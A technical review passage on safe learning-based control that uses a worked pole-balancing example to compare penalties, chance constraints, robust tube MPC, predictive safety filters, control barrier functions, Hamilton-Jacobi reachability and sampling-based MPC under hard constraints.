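# Learned controllers under hard safety constraints: open problems of feasibility, exploration and data reuse

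## The control problem and what a hard safety guarantee rests on

Control theory is the study of how to steer a changing system by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it. A thermostat is a simple example; autopilots, insulin pumps and walking robots are harder ones. Learning-based control derives part of the steering rule from recorded data, usually because nobody can write down an accurate enough model beforehand. In *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) count 182 papers in one large control conference's sessions on the subject since 2016. Learning-based control becomes difficult when the system also has limits that it must never cross, including while the data are still being collected.

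### The vocabulary and a running example

The state x is a list of numbers describing the system at a given moment, such as the position and speed of a vehicle. The input u is whatever the controller can set, such as a motor's torque. The disturbance w is everything else that changes the state, such as gusts, friction and errors in the model. Time runs in steps, and a rule x⁺ = f(x, u, w) gives the next state. A policy, or controller, maps the measured state to an input, and a learned controller is a policy with some part learned from data. A cost assigns a number to each state and input, and the designer wants the total to be low. A constraint is a limit on states and inputs.

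One small system serves for all the worked examples:

x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, with |x| ≤ 1, |u| ≤ 0.3 and |w| ≤ w̄.

The state x can represent the tilt of a pole that a weak motor holds upright. Without control or wind, the tilt grows by 20% per step. At each step, the motor can change the tilt by an amount u of at most 0.3 in either direction, and the wind can change it by an amount w of at most w̄ in either direction. The controller makes predictions with the nominal model x⁺ = 1.2x + u, which leaves out the wind. A residual is the recorded next state minus the nominal prediction, which here equals w. The uncertainty set is the set the designer assumes will contain every future residual, here the interval from −w̄ to w̄.

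### Why a penalty leaves violations possible

Reinforcement learning (RL) looks for a good policy by trial and error. An algorithm runs a policy on the real system or a simulator, records the cost of each step, and adjusts the policy's parameters to reduce the expected total cost. In its basic form, RL needs no model of the system, but it does need exploration, which means applying inputs other than the currently preferred one to learn from the results. Without exploration, the algorithm would have no records of the alternatives. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* that standard RL algorithms don't guarantee safety either during training or after deployment.

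The common remedy is to add a penalty to the cost whenever the system breaks a limit. But RL minimises expected cost, so the optimal policy will risk a violation if the saving exceeds the expected penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 units, and a shortcut saves 1 unit but has a one-in-2,000 chance of causing a violation. The expected penalty is half a unit, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. Raising the penalty to 10,000 units rules out this shortcut, but the policy will still take any that saves 1 unit with a chance of violation below one in 10,000.

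Penalties work better in deterministic systems. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that in such systems there is a finite penalty above which every optimal controller avoids failure wherever it can be avoided, and still does the original task as well as any safe controller could. The proof assumes that once failure is unavoidable, it occurs within some fixed number of steps T_f. The sufficient penalty it derives contains the factor γ^(−T_f), where γ is the per-step discount on future rewards. With γ = 0.9 and T_f = 50, that factor is about 194, and engineers often cannot compute the minimum penalty. The theorem also concerns only the optimal controller reached at the end of learning, and the paper does not address how to get there without failing along the way.

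Real training rarely reaches that end point. A smooth penalty, such as a quadratic one, typically needs an infinite coefficient to match the constrained problem exactly, according to *CSPO* (2026), and large coefficients make the gradients noisier and the policy overcautious. A learned policy also only approximates the optimal one, which *RL-Guided PAC-NMPC for Probabilistically-Safe Perception-Based Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) gives as another reason to expect violations, especially in situations unlike the training data. Penalising predicted violations can still miss real ones, as *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) acknowledges, because the predictions come from the nominal model and the disturbed system can break a limit that the predicted trajectory satisfies.

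Penalties can still be useful. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on which penalty methods found controllers that met the constraints and outperformed an algorithm designed for constrained problems. This is good evidence about the benchmark's tasks, but a guarantee that a controller will always meet a hard constraint is a much stronger claim.

### Three requirements that share the word "safe"

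*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) ranks safety requirements on three levels. Most disputes over whether a method is "safe" come from confusing these levels.

A **hard constraint** must hold at every time step for every disturbance that the designer considers possible. For the pole, |x| ≤ 1 must hold however the wind varies within ±w̄.

A **chance constraint** must hold with at least a stated probability. The guarantee's strength depends heavily on whether that probability applies to each step or to a whole run. If each step is safe with probability 99% and the steps are independent, a run of 100 steps has only a 37% chance of having no violations.

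A **budget on expected cumulative violations** limits the average number of violations, for instance to ten per run. Brunke and colleagues place such a budget at their lowest safety level, alongside penalties, because it only encourages constraint satisfaction.

Two policies that meet the same budget can differ greatly on the chance constraint. Suppose each run lasts 1,000 steps and the budget allows an average of ten violations per run. A policy that breaks the limit on exactly ten steps of every run meets the budget, but none of its runs is free of violations. A policy that breaks the limit on all 1,000 steps of one run in 100 also meets the budget if the other 99% of its runs are free of violations.

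The probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number of violations, so a small enough budget on expected violations guarantees a chance constraint. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses this inequality to replace a whole-run chance constraint with a stricter budget. For example, a budget of 0.01 expected violations per run guarantees a 99% chance constraint. The converse doesn't hold, because the policy with rare disasters meets that chance constraint but averages ten violations per run, so the budget excludes it.

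A penalty also cannot simply replace a budget. Massiani and colleagues give a two-state example in which the best policy within the budget picks the failing input 10% of the time. Only one penalty value makes that policy optimal, but it also makes both inputs equally valuable, so a policy that fails every time is optimal too.

The labels in the literature can be confusing because even "hard" violation may be a total over many training episodes. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, define both "soft" and "hard" violation this way. In the soft total, a surplus of safety in one episode cancels a shortfall in another, so if episodes alternate between 0.1 above the requirement and 0.1 below it, the soft violation is zero however long training lasts. The hard total adds up only the shortfalls, so it would grow steadily in this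 case. Zhou and colleagues prove that their algorithm keeps the hard total growing more slowly than the number of episodes, but they state that this does not make any single episode safe. They also prove weaker bounds for the policy that includes exploratory actions than for the one the algorithm returns, which matters because a robot can collide with something in training even if its final policy never would.

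Chance constraints can come with guarantees during training. Mestres and colleagues show that, from a safe starting policy, the expected constraint violation stays below a small margin through K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the failure probability allowed per update. For a typical chance constraint, a sampling error of 0.01 and δ̄ = 0.001, their formula requires well over 100,000 episodes per update, and the guaranteed probability falls to 90% after 100 updates. They trained in simulation and acknowledge that their practical implementation does not meet some of the theory's assumptions.

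### The largest safe set of the running example

A hard constraint needs more than a check that the present state is within its limits. Suppose w̄ = 0.15 and the pole starts at x = 0.9, inside its limits. The motor pushes back at its maximum, u = −0.3, while the wind blows steadily at +0.15. The next states are 0.93, 0.966 and 1.009. The third is outside the limits, and no controller could have prevented this.

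What matters is the safe set, a set of states from which some controller can satisfy the constraints forever, whatever the disturbance in the uncertainty set. For the pole it is easy to find by hand. By symmetry, try an interval |x| ≤ r. Its edge x = r is the hardest place to be. The strongest push gives 1.2r − 0.3, the worst wind adds w̄, and the result must not exceed r:

1.2r − 0.3 + w̄ ≤ r, so r ≤ (0.3 − w̄)/0.2.

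Since the constraint also demands |x| ≤ 1, the largest safe set is

|x| ≤ min(1, (0.3 − w̄)/0.2).

The formula holds for w̄ up to 0.25. The interval must be at least as wide as the spread the wind produces in one step, which means r ≥ w̄. When w̄ exceeds 0.25, this condition fails and no safe set exists.

For w̄ = 0.1 the fraction is 0.2/0.2 = 1, so the safe set is the whole interval. But there is no margin at x = 1, where the only acceptable input is −0.3 and the worst wind then returns the pole to exactly 1.

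*Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (Rungger and Tabuada, 2016) treats the general problem. The classical method, due to Dimitri Bertsekas, starts from the full constraint set and repeatedly discards the states from which no input can guarantee that the next state lies in the current set. For the pole with w̄ = 0.1, the method stops at once. With w̄ = 0.15, the half-width starts at 1, 0.958, 0.924, 0.895 and keeps shrinking towards 0.75 without reaching it. Every set along the way still contains states from which no controller can guarantee that the constraints will hold, so a set obtained by stopping early cannot be relied on as safe. Rungger and Tabuada therefore construct two approximations that do have guarantees, one from inside the true set and one from outside that tolerates a small, chosen constraint violation.

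The safe set also determines the permitted inputs, which are those that keep the next state in the safe set under every disturbance in the uncertainty set. At x = 0.5, the set of permitted inputs shrinks quickly as the bound grows.

| Disturbance bound w̄ | Largest safe set | Inputs permitted at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1 to 1 | −0.3 to 0.3 (all) |
| 0.15 | −0.75 to 0.75 | −0.3 to 0 |
| 0.20 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.3 only |
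| 0.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 | none (x is outside the safe set) |

### What data alone cannot certify

The discussion so far takes w̄ as given, but a learned controller has to get it from somewhere, and the obvious source is the record of past residuals. Zanon and Gros (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC*, explain why this record cannot be enough ("Fundamental Limitation 1"). Without a further assumption about the system, it is impossible to guarantee with probability one, from a finite data set, that a predicted set of next states contains every transition that can occur, unless that set is the entire state space. No controller can guarantee that a limit holds if the next state could be anywhere.

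Suppose 1,000 recorded residuals all lie within ±0.1, so the designer sets w̄ = 0.1, but each step has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a gust of 0.15. The chance that 1,000 records contain no such gust is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the pole is at x = 1 when the gust comes, even the full push of −0.3 leaves it at 1.05. Collecting ten times as many records helps, but the same problem remains for gusts that are ten times rarer. If the wind has no upper bound, as in the usual Gaussian noise model, no hard guarantee exists for the pole, however much data there is.

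So every hard guarantee is conditional. More generally, Brunke and colleagues note that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in the problem formulation. Four conditions recur, and the pole example makes it easy to see how much each one matters. All the figures below use w̄ = 0.1.

- **A disturbance bound.** The gust of 0.15 shows what happens when it is wrong.
- **A model class**, meaning an assumption about the form of the dynamics. If the true growth factor is 1.25 and the designer treats 1.2 as exact, the best input at x = 1 can still end at 1.05. The true safe set stops at 0.8.
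- **An initial safe set.** The controller has to start somewhere that a known safe policy can handle. No later learning rescues a start from a doomed state.
- **State measurement.** If the pole is at 1 and the sensor reads 0.95, an input of −0.24 looks permissible, and the worst wind takes the pole to 1.06.

Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the assumptions and guarantees of each family of learning methods. Linear regression requires a linear or otherwise fixed structure, but can then support robust constraint satisfaction. Gaussian processes, which predict an unknown function with error bars, require prior assumptions about the function and the noise. Model-free RL assumes very little, and the table lists its guarantees as "none intrinsic".

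### One loop, four problems

In Zanon and Gros's scheme, recorded transitions determine the uncertainty set, which in turn determines which inputs the controller may apply. Either robust MPC or a safety filter can enforce this restriction. Robust MPC plans against every disturbance in the set, while a safety filter replaces inputs it cannot certify. The applied inputs then determine which states the system visits, and so which transitions are recorded next. This loop creates four practical problems.

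Feasibility is the most immediate problem. Suppose the pole stands at 0.9 under an assumed w̄ of 0.1, and a residual of 0.15 is observed. The assumed disturbance set must grow to include it, which shrinks the safe set to 0.75 and leaves the pole outside. Zanon and Gros note that an optimisation-based controller may then have no solution to its problem, so it computes no input and stops working. Their basic feasibility proof covers only fixed parameters, whereas a learning controller's parameters change. They relax the state constraints with a penalty so that a solution always exists, but note that this restores feasibility without restoring safety.

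Safety constraints limit exploration because the controller can only try permitted inputs. With w̄ = 0.2 and the pole at 0.5, the only permitted input is −0.3, so data from that state can't separate the effect of the input from a constant push by the wind, no matter how many records there are.

Data reuse is a problem because each residual depends on the model used to compute it. If learning revises the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.15, every old residual changes by 0.05x. Anyone who kept the full records can recompute the residuals, but if only the extremes were kept, say ±0.1, the matching states are lost and the new bound must allow for the worst case, ±0.15. Zanon and Gros use the nominal model to compress their data, and concede that the efficiency is lost once the model's parameters change.

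If the assumed disturbance set is too large, the result is conservatism, which means the controller gives up performance to guard against disturbances that cannot happen. Suppose the wind never exceeds 0.1 but the designer assumes it can reach 0.2. The controller then keeps the pole within 0.5 and pushes at full strength at that edge, although any input would be safe there. Because it never visits states beyond 0.5, it collects no data showing that the wind is equally mild in those states. Data from within 0.5 cannot prove the smaller bound either, because a long run of small residuals does not rule out a larger one without a further assumption.

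## Choosing the mechanism that enforces the constraints

The pole's safe set is an interval that can be worked out by hand. The safe set for a drone or a robot arm is more complicated, so the controller needs another way to tell which inputs are permitted. Engineers mostly choose among four mechanisms. Robust MPC and the predictive safety filter search for a safe plan at every time step. A control barrier function describes a safe set with a formula, and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set in advance and stores it. The mechanisms differ mainly in when the heavy computation happens and what the proof has to assume.

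### Robust MPC as the policy

Model predictive control (MPC) uses the nominal model to plan the next N inputs, where N is called the horizon. It applies the first input, measures the new state and plans again. Tube MPC, the standard robust version, accounts for the wind by surrounding the plan with a tube that contains every possible real trajectory and keeping the whole tube within the limits.

Let w̄ = 0.1. Let z_i be the tilt predicted i steps ahead, v_i the planned input, and e_i the gap between the real tilt and z_i. If the motor only applied the planned inputs, the gap would grow by 20% at each step, and the wind could add another 0.1. The worst-case gap would be 0.1, then 0.22, then 0.364, and would exceed 1 by the seventh step, so no plan could guarantee that the tilt stays within its limit.

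The plan therefore includes feedback. The motor applies v_i − 0.7e_i, so the gap follows

e_{i+1} = 1.2e_i − 0.7e_i + w = 0.5e_i + w.

The worst-case error ε_i is then given by ε_{i+1} = 0.5ε_i + 0.1, starting from ε_0 = 0, and the error set is the interval from −ε_i to ε_i. Zanon and Gros use the same recursion for systems with many states, with matrices in place of 1.2 and 0.7.

Constraint tightening keeps the real tilt within 1 by requiring the predicted tilt to stay within 1 − ε_i. It also requires the planned input to stay within 0.3 − 0.7ε_i, which leaves enough of the motor's range for the feedback.

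| Steps ahead | Error bound | Limit on predicted tilt | Limit on planned input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.825 | 0.1775 |
| Many | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The constraint still applies after the plan's N steps, so the plan must end in a terminal set, where a simple control law can keep the system within its limits forever. Under the law u = −0.7x, the real pole follows x⁺ = 0.5x + w. An interval |x| ≤ r maps into itself if 0.5r + 0.1 ≤ r, which means r ≥ 0.2. The motor can supply the input if 0.7r ≤ 0.3, which means r ≤ 0.43. With r = 0.4, which meets both conditions, the predicted tilt must end within 0.4 − ε_N of zero, because the real tilt at the end of the plan can differ from the prediction by up to ε_N.

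At each time t, the controller minimises its cost over the planned inputs, subject to

z_0 = x(t) and z_{i+1} = 1.2z_i + v_i,

|z_i| ≤ 1 − ε_i and |v_i| ≤ 0.3 − 0.7ε_i for i = 0, …, N−1,

|z_N| ≤ 0.4 − ε_N.

It then applies v_0. A variant called rigid tube MPC uses the final limits, 0.8 and 0.16, at every step, but lets the plan start at any tilt z_0 within 0.2 of the measured tilt x. The motor then applies v_0 − 0.7(x − z_0). *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) uses this form.

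### Why the optimisation keeps having a solution

Recursive feasibility means that if the optimisation has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. The proof constructs the next solution from the present one.

Suppose a solution exists at time t, the motor applies v_0, and the wind adds w. The pole is now at z_1 + w. Drop the first step of the old plan, add the feedback's response to w, and finish with the terminal law. The new tilts y_i and inputs q_i are

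y_i = z_{i+1} + 0.5^i w for i = 0, …, N−1,

q_i = v_{i+1} − 0.7 × 0.5^i w for i = 0, …, N−2,

q_{N−1} = −0.7y_{N−1} and y_N = 0.5y_{N−1}.

*System Level Disturbance Reachable Sets and their Application to Tube-based MPC* (2021) uses this kind of candidate for linear systems in general. We still need to check that the candidate meets every condition.

**The model.** Substituting y_i and q_i gives 1.2y_i + q_i = z_{i+2} + 0.5^{i+1} w, which is y_{i+1}.

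Step i of the new plan was step i+1 of the old plan, where the tightened limit on the tilt was 1 − ε_{i+1}. The correction for the wind changes the tilt by at most 0.1 × 0.5^i, which equals ε_{i+1} − ε_i, so the new tilt stays within 1 − ε_i. Multiplying the error terms by 0.7 gives the same result for the inputs. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) explains the general principle that tightening increases along the horizon, so each remaining step of the old plan faces a looser limit when it moves one step closer.

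The old plan ended in the terminal set, within 0.4 − ε_N, so after the correction y_{N−1} is within 0.4 − ε_{N−1}. The terminal law then needs an input of at most 0.28 − 0.7ε_{N−1}, which is inside the input limit, and brings the predicted tilt to within 0.2 − 0.5ε_{N−1}. Since 0.5ε_{N−1} = ε_N − 0.1, this bound equals 0.3 − ε_N, which is inside the terminal limit of 0.4 − ε_N.

So a solution exists at time t+1 and, by the same argument, at all later times. Every solution starts from the measured tilt, which must be within 1, so the real pole always satisfies the constraint.

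For example, with N = 3 and a start at x = 0.6, the inputs −0.3, −0.2 and −0.16 give predicted tilts of 0.42, 0.304 and 0.205, the last of which is inside the terminal limit of 0.225. A gust of +0.1 then puts the pole at 0.52 instead of 0.42. The candidate's inputs (−0.27, −0.195 and −0.161) and the resulting tilts (0.354, 0.230 and 0.115) are all within their limits.

If the solver runs out of time, the controller can also fall back on the candidate by applying q_0. But the proof depends on ε_i staying fixed, so an update that enlarges the uncertainty set can invalidate it.

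The horizon N determines where the controller can start. For the pole, a solution exists exactly when |x| ≤ 1 − 0.6/1.2^N. This bound is 0.65 for N = 3, 0.90 for N = 10 and 0.98 for N = 20, compared with 1 for the largest safe set. A longer horizon therefore recovers nearly all of the safe set from a small terminal set, but it makes the optimisation larger.

### What learning can tune, and what nonlinearity costs

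In Zanon and Gros's scheme, the MPC optimisation is the learned policy. RL may adjust the weights in the objective, the nominal model, the feedback gain and the shape of the uncertainty set. This requires the derivatives of the solution with respect to each parameter, which take little extra computation because the solver has already done most of the calculation. Each update must keep every recorded transition inside the set of transitions that the controller plans for.

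The feasibility proof does not depend on the cost function, so RL can change the cost weights at any time without affecting feasibility. Changing the feedback gain can affect feasibility because the gain determines how much the constraints are tightened. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.2 would loosen the final limits from 0.8 and 0.16 to 0.9 and 0.18. But the error sets and terminal set would also change, so a solution that was feasible under the old gain may not be feasible under the new one.

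For a linear model with linear limits, the tightening requires only small linear programs, which the designer can solve beforehand. The run-time optimisation is a quadratic program (QP), which minimises a quadratic cost under linear constraints, and solvers reliably find its global optimum. If the solver works through the horizon stage by stage, the computation per iteration grows in proportion to N and roughly with the cube of the number of states and inputs, which is manageable for dozens of states.

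Nonlinear systems are harder to handle. Zanon and Gros keep a linear model and treat any nonlinearity as part of the disturbance. If the pole had a nonlinear term of up to 0.05 on top of wind of up to 0.1, the designer would need w̄ = 0.15, and the largest safe set would shrink from 1 to 0.75. In 2019 they judged that fully nonlinear robust MPC typically requires too much computation to be practical.

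*Guaranteed Robust Nonlinear MPC via Disturbance Feedback* (Leeman, Köhler and Zeilinger, 2025) has since reduced that burden. Its controller linearises the system around the plan, so the approximation only has to be good near the plan. One of its error bounds is the disturbance plus a curvature term that grows with the square of the distance from the plan. The optimisation sets the plan, the feedback gains and the permitted distance together, so the tube can be wider where there is room.

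The shifted-plan argument doesn't carry over directly, because a new plan brings a new linearisation. Leeman and colleagues therefore let the nominal plan start away from the measured state. An auxiliary trajectory accounts for the difference, so the previous plan remains usable as a candidate. Their theorem guarantees recursive feasibility for smooth systems if the error bound is valid, a suitable terminal set exists and the first optimisation has a solution. In a simulated rocket landing, the average delay was 19.7 milliseconds per iteration. Leeman and colleagues also suggest tuning the error bound from data and samples, but the guarantee then depends on the tuned bound being valid.

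### The predictive safety filter

In robust MPC, the optimisation pursues the task and enforces the limits at once. A predictive safety filter leaves the task to a separate learned policy. It has the same constraints as the MPC problem above, but a different objective:

minimise |v_0 − u_L|,

where u_L is the input the learned policy proposes. If some safe plan begins with u_L, the minimum is zero and the filter passes u_L unchanged. Otherwise it applies the nearest input from which a safe plan exists. The recursive feasibility proof carries over because it doesn't involve the objective.

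Suppose the pole is at 0.6 and the learned policy proposes u = 0. With a horizon of N = 3, the filter allows only inputs up to −0.24, so it overrides the proposal. With N = 10, it allows inputs up to 0.06 and passes the proposal. The largest safe set would allow inputs up to 0.18, so a short horizon can force many corrections that safety doesn't require.

Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, argue that a short horizon is often enough for safety. A controller can check that a car is still able to brake by predicting only a short way ahead, but it must predict much further to drive comfortably. A short horizon is riskier for the pole because its motor is weak and its tilt grows on its own.

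*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) relaxes the requirement on the terminal set. From any state in the set, a known terminal controller must keep the system within its limits forever, but the system may leave the set. This makes the set easier to find but gives up recursive feasibility, so the optimisation may have no solution at a later step. When that happens, the filter returns to the last successful plan and solves the problem again over the steps that remain. Once those run out, it switches to the terminal controller.

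The backup can be found without solving a new optimisation. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) gives an explicit feedback rule for linear systems that keeps the system within the constraints for N steps and returns it to the safe set by the end. Schoellig and colleagues describe model predictive shielding, which simulates a fixed backup policy from the next state and rejects the proposed input if the simulation fails. Simulation takes much less computation than optimisation, but the shield may reject inputs that a better backup policy would have made safe.

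Some predictive filters do not enforce hard constraints. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter guarantees that the whole run stays within its limits with at least a chosen probability. The filter from Wabersich and colleagues instead guarantees a probability of staying within the limits at each time step, which lets it handle unbounded noise. *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) deals with disturbances larger than the designer expected, and adds a mechanism to bring the system back within its limits after a violation.

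A filter takes about as much computation as MPC with the same model and horizon. Its advantage is that it works with any policy, including a large neural network or a person, although its corrections can affect the policy's final performance.

### Control barrier functions and the limits of the motor

A control barrier function b(x) is zero on the edge of a safe set and positive inside it, so it measures the remaining margin. The filter looks only one step ahead. It applies the input closest to u_L that satisfies

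b(x⁺) ≥ (1 − γ)b(x)

for every disturbance in the uncertainty set. The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, is the largest fraction of the margin that the system may lose in one step. If b starts positive and the filter always finds an input, b never becomes negative.

This optimisation has only one unknown per input. Schoellig and colleagues note that in continuous time it becomes a quadratic program if the input enters the dynamics linearly. In discrete time it may be nonconvex, so a solver can get stuck at a suboptimal solution.

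For the pole, the obvious choice is b(x) = 1 − |x|. For positive tilts, the condition sets an upper limit on the input:

u ≤ γ(1 − x) − 0.2x − w̄.

With w̄ = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the motor can always satisfy the condition. At x = 0.6, the upper limit is −0.02. Raising γ to 1 increases it to 0.18, the limit from the largest safe set.

With w̄ = 0.15 the same function fails. Suppose the pole is at 0.9, γ is 1 and the learned policy outputs 0. The filter applies −0.23, and the worst wind takes the pole to exactly 1. The condition now requires an input of −0.35 or stronger, but the motor can supply only −0.3, so the program has no solution.

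A smaller γ makes the filter intervene earlier, but the condition can still become impossible to meet. With γ = 0.1, a pole that starts at 0.7, inside the largest safe set, reaches 0.84 after six steps if the policy keeps proposing 0 and the wind stays at its worst. The condition then requires −0.302, again more than the motor can give. The filter met its condition at every earlier step, but the pole still left the safe set at 0.75 because the formula for b ignores the motor's limit.

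Using b(x) = 0.75 − |x| solves this problem because it equals zero exactly at the edge of the largest safe set. With γ = 0.5, for example, the motor can then always meet the condition. But this requires knowing the safe set beforehand, which is hard for any larger system. Schoellig and colleagues describe barrier functions as generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems, and the sets these functions certify are generally smaller than the largest safe set.

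Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review on Control Barrier Functions*, trace infeasibility to input bounds and conflicts between constraints, and conclude that tuning parameters like γ cannot fully resolve it. They also describe a large γ as the strict setting that can make the program infeasible. This is true only outside the safe set, where b is negative and the condition forces a return. Inside the set, a larger γ loosens the condition, as the pole shows.

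The remedies in their review offer different levels of protection. Slack variables relax the condition for a penalty, like the one Zanon and Gros use, so the hard constraint can be violated. Auxiliary variables adjust the condition over time and limit how long recovery takes, but still permit a temporary violation. Backup barrier functions hand control to a certified backup controller when the main program has no solution. Only this remedy can preserve a hard guarantee, provided the handover happens while the backup controller can still keep the system safe.

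Machine learning can help find a better condition. *Learning for feasible and safe control with control barrier functions* (Xiao, Belta and Cassandras, 2026) offers two approaches. The first learns parameters for the barrier conditions that keep the programs solvable by as wide a margin as possible. The second, for cases where feasibility depends heavily on the starting state, learns from samples which states lead to infeasible programs and adds another barrier condition to keep the system away from them. The second approach addresses the cause of the pole's failure, but its protection depends on the accuracy of the learned boundary, which Xiao and colleagues improve through repeated training. For example, a boundary learned as 0.77 instead of 0.75 would still admit some states that lead to infeasible programs.

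Their tutorial focuses on constraints that the input affects only indirectly. A car's engine changes its speed at once but its position only later, so a condition on position alone may not involve the present input. High-order barrier functions handle this by also constraining how fast the margin changes. When braking is limited, each extra condition can make the program infeasible.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

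Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest safe set directly. It assigns each state x a value V(x), the worst constraint violation that will ever occur from x if the controller acts as well as possible. The safe set consists of the states with V(x) ≤ 0. A negative value means the system always keeps some margin from violating the constraints. If there are disturbances, such as wind, V(x) is computed as if they always do the most harm possible.

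For the pole, one can start with V_0(x) = |x| − 1 and repeat

V_{j+1}(x) = max{ |x| − 1, min over u of max over w of V_j(1.2x + u + w) }.

The first term is the current violation, and the second is the worst future violation. With w̄ = 0.15, the states with V_j ≤ 0 are the same shrinking intervals that Bertsekas's method produces.

All of this happens before the system starts. At run time, the filter looks up V at the next state. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (Didier, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, which passes any input that keeps the next state in the safe set and otherwise substitutes the input that minimises V. With w̄ = 0.1 and the pole at 0.6, a proposed input of 0.18 passes. If the proposal is 0.19, the safe controller replaces it and may apply −0.3, the full input in the opposite direction.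 A gentler filter can use V as a barrier function and choose 0.18 instead.

The designer doesn't have to guess a barrier function or choose a horizon, and the filter intervenes only where it must. But the filter needs a table that covers the whole state space. With 100 grid points per state variable, the table for the pole has 100 entries. A system with six state variables needs 10^12 entries, or eight terabytes at eight bytes per entry, and one with twelve would need 10^24 entries.

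Designers can compute V for a simpler model with fewer states, but the guarantee then relies on a model that differs from the real system. Didier and colleagues point out that the resulting errors affect both the safe set and the safe controller. Neural networks can approximate V for larger systems, but according to the same paper, formally verifying such learned certificates is still an open problem.

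### Sampling-based predictive control

Sampling-based MPC replaces the optimisation solver with many random simulations. In model predictive path integral control (MPPI), the controller adds random noise to a nominal input sequence to create M variations. It simulates each one and weights it by exp(−S/λ), where S is the simulated cost and λ sets how strongly the weights favour plans with lower S. The new plan is the weighted average of the variations. The method needs no derivatives and handles complicated dynamics and obstacles well.

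One of the two reasons recursive feasibility generally fails is that a finite batch of samples may contain no safe plan even when one exists. For example, suppose the pole is at 0.6, w̄ = 0.1, N = 3, and each input is drawn uniformly from its permitted range. Only about one sequence in 1,500 satisfies the terminal condition, so a batch of 1,000 has about an even chance of containing none. Sampling around the previous plan improves the odds but still cannot guarantee a safe plan at every step.

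Averaging safe plans can also produce an unsafe one when there are obstacles. If half the good samples steer a car left around a tree and half steer it right, the average drives into the tree. This cannot happen with the pole, because its model is linear and its limits are intervals, so the average of safe plans is also safe. Many sampling schemes also have no terminal set, so a plan that is safe over its whole horizon may still end in a state from which a later violation is unavoidable.

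The MPPI average solves a weighted least-squares problem without constraints. ReSQ-MPPI, a method by Didier and colleagues, adds the state limits, input limits and terminal set to that problem. If the average is already safe, the solution leaves it unchanged. If not, a standard nonlinear solver runs for a few iterations to search for a safe plan close to it. A reachability table for a simpler model steers the samples towards safe regions, which gives the solver a better starting point.

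In simulated navigation and racing, ReSQ-MPPI was safer and performed better than plain MPPI, MPC and sampling with a reachability filter. The terminal set adds what was missing for recursive feasibility, but the solver must still find a feasible plan in the few iterations it has. The formulation also assumes that the model predicts the next state exactly, so a guarantee that holds in wind would also need the constraint tightening used in tube MPC.

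*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (Jun and Joa, 2026) covers the related case of a learned policy that proposes several manoeuvres with different probabilities. The filter looks for one feasible trajectory that is likely under the whole mixture of manoeuvres, so it can switch to another manoeuvre when an obstacle blocks the most probable one. In 100 simulated parking scenarios, the filtered policy reached a goal 98 times with a one-second horizon and 99 times with a two-second horizon, without any collisions.

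That is a good record, but the optimisation has no terminal set, so the usual proof of recursive feasibility is unavailable. The simulated car is also unusually easy to keep from crashing. It reaches any commanded speed within a tenth of a second and drives at no more than 3 metres per second, so it can stop within 0.3 metres. On a heavy vehicle, the same filter could find a collision-free two-second plan that leaves the vehicle too close to a wall to brake in time.

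### The choice that remains

The table compares the mechanisms in their usual forms. All its guarantees also require a valid disturbance bound and accurate state measurement.

| Mechanism | Work at each step | Work beforehand | What the proof needs | Growth with dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust MPC | Optimise a plan over N steps | Feedback gain, error sets, terminal set | A feasible start and a valid terminal set | Moderate for linear models; nonlinear programs are harder and may stall |
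| Predictive safety filter | Find a safe plan that starts near the proposed input | As for robust MPC | As for robust MPC, or a saved backup plan | As for robust MPC |
| Barrier-function filter | Solve a small one-step program | A barrier function | A barrier function that respects the input limits | Cheap at run time; finding the function is the obstacle |
| Reachability filter | Look up a stored value | The value function on a grid | A table accurate enough to trust near the edge | Exponential beforehand |
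| Sampling-based MPC | Simulate and average many plans | Little | No general proof without added constraints | Safe samples become harder to find |

No mechanism yet handles many state variables and strong nonlinearity in real time with a proof of safety. Linear robust MPC meets all of these requirements except handling strong nonlinearity, while reachability analysis falls short only in the number of state variables it can handle. A barrier-function filter could in principle meet them all, but only for systems where someone has found a suitable barrier function.

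Leeman and colleagues' method probably comes closest, since it is general, fast in simulation and has a proof. But the proof requires dynamics that are twice continuously differentiable, which excludes the sudden impacts of a walking robot's feet. The method's curvature term also grows with the nonlinearity, so for a strongly nonlinear system the tube may become too wide to fit within the limits. The theorem guarantees that a solution exists, but a solver may not find it in time because the problem is nonconvex.

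Early stopping is less of a concern for linear systems. *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* shows that the solutions its algorithm returns when stopped early preserve recursive feasibility if the full constraint set is itself a safe set. The pole meets that condition at w̄ = 0.1 but not at w̄ = 0.15.

For large robots, designers often settle for two layers of control. A certified controller plans with a simplified model, and a faster controller follows that plan on the full robot. Didier and colleagues note that the safety margins must then cover the difference between the simplified model and the full robot, which makes the system more conservative. The guarantee depends on how well the designer can bound that difference.

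## Building the uncertainty set from data

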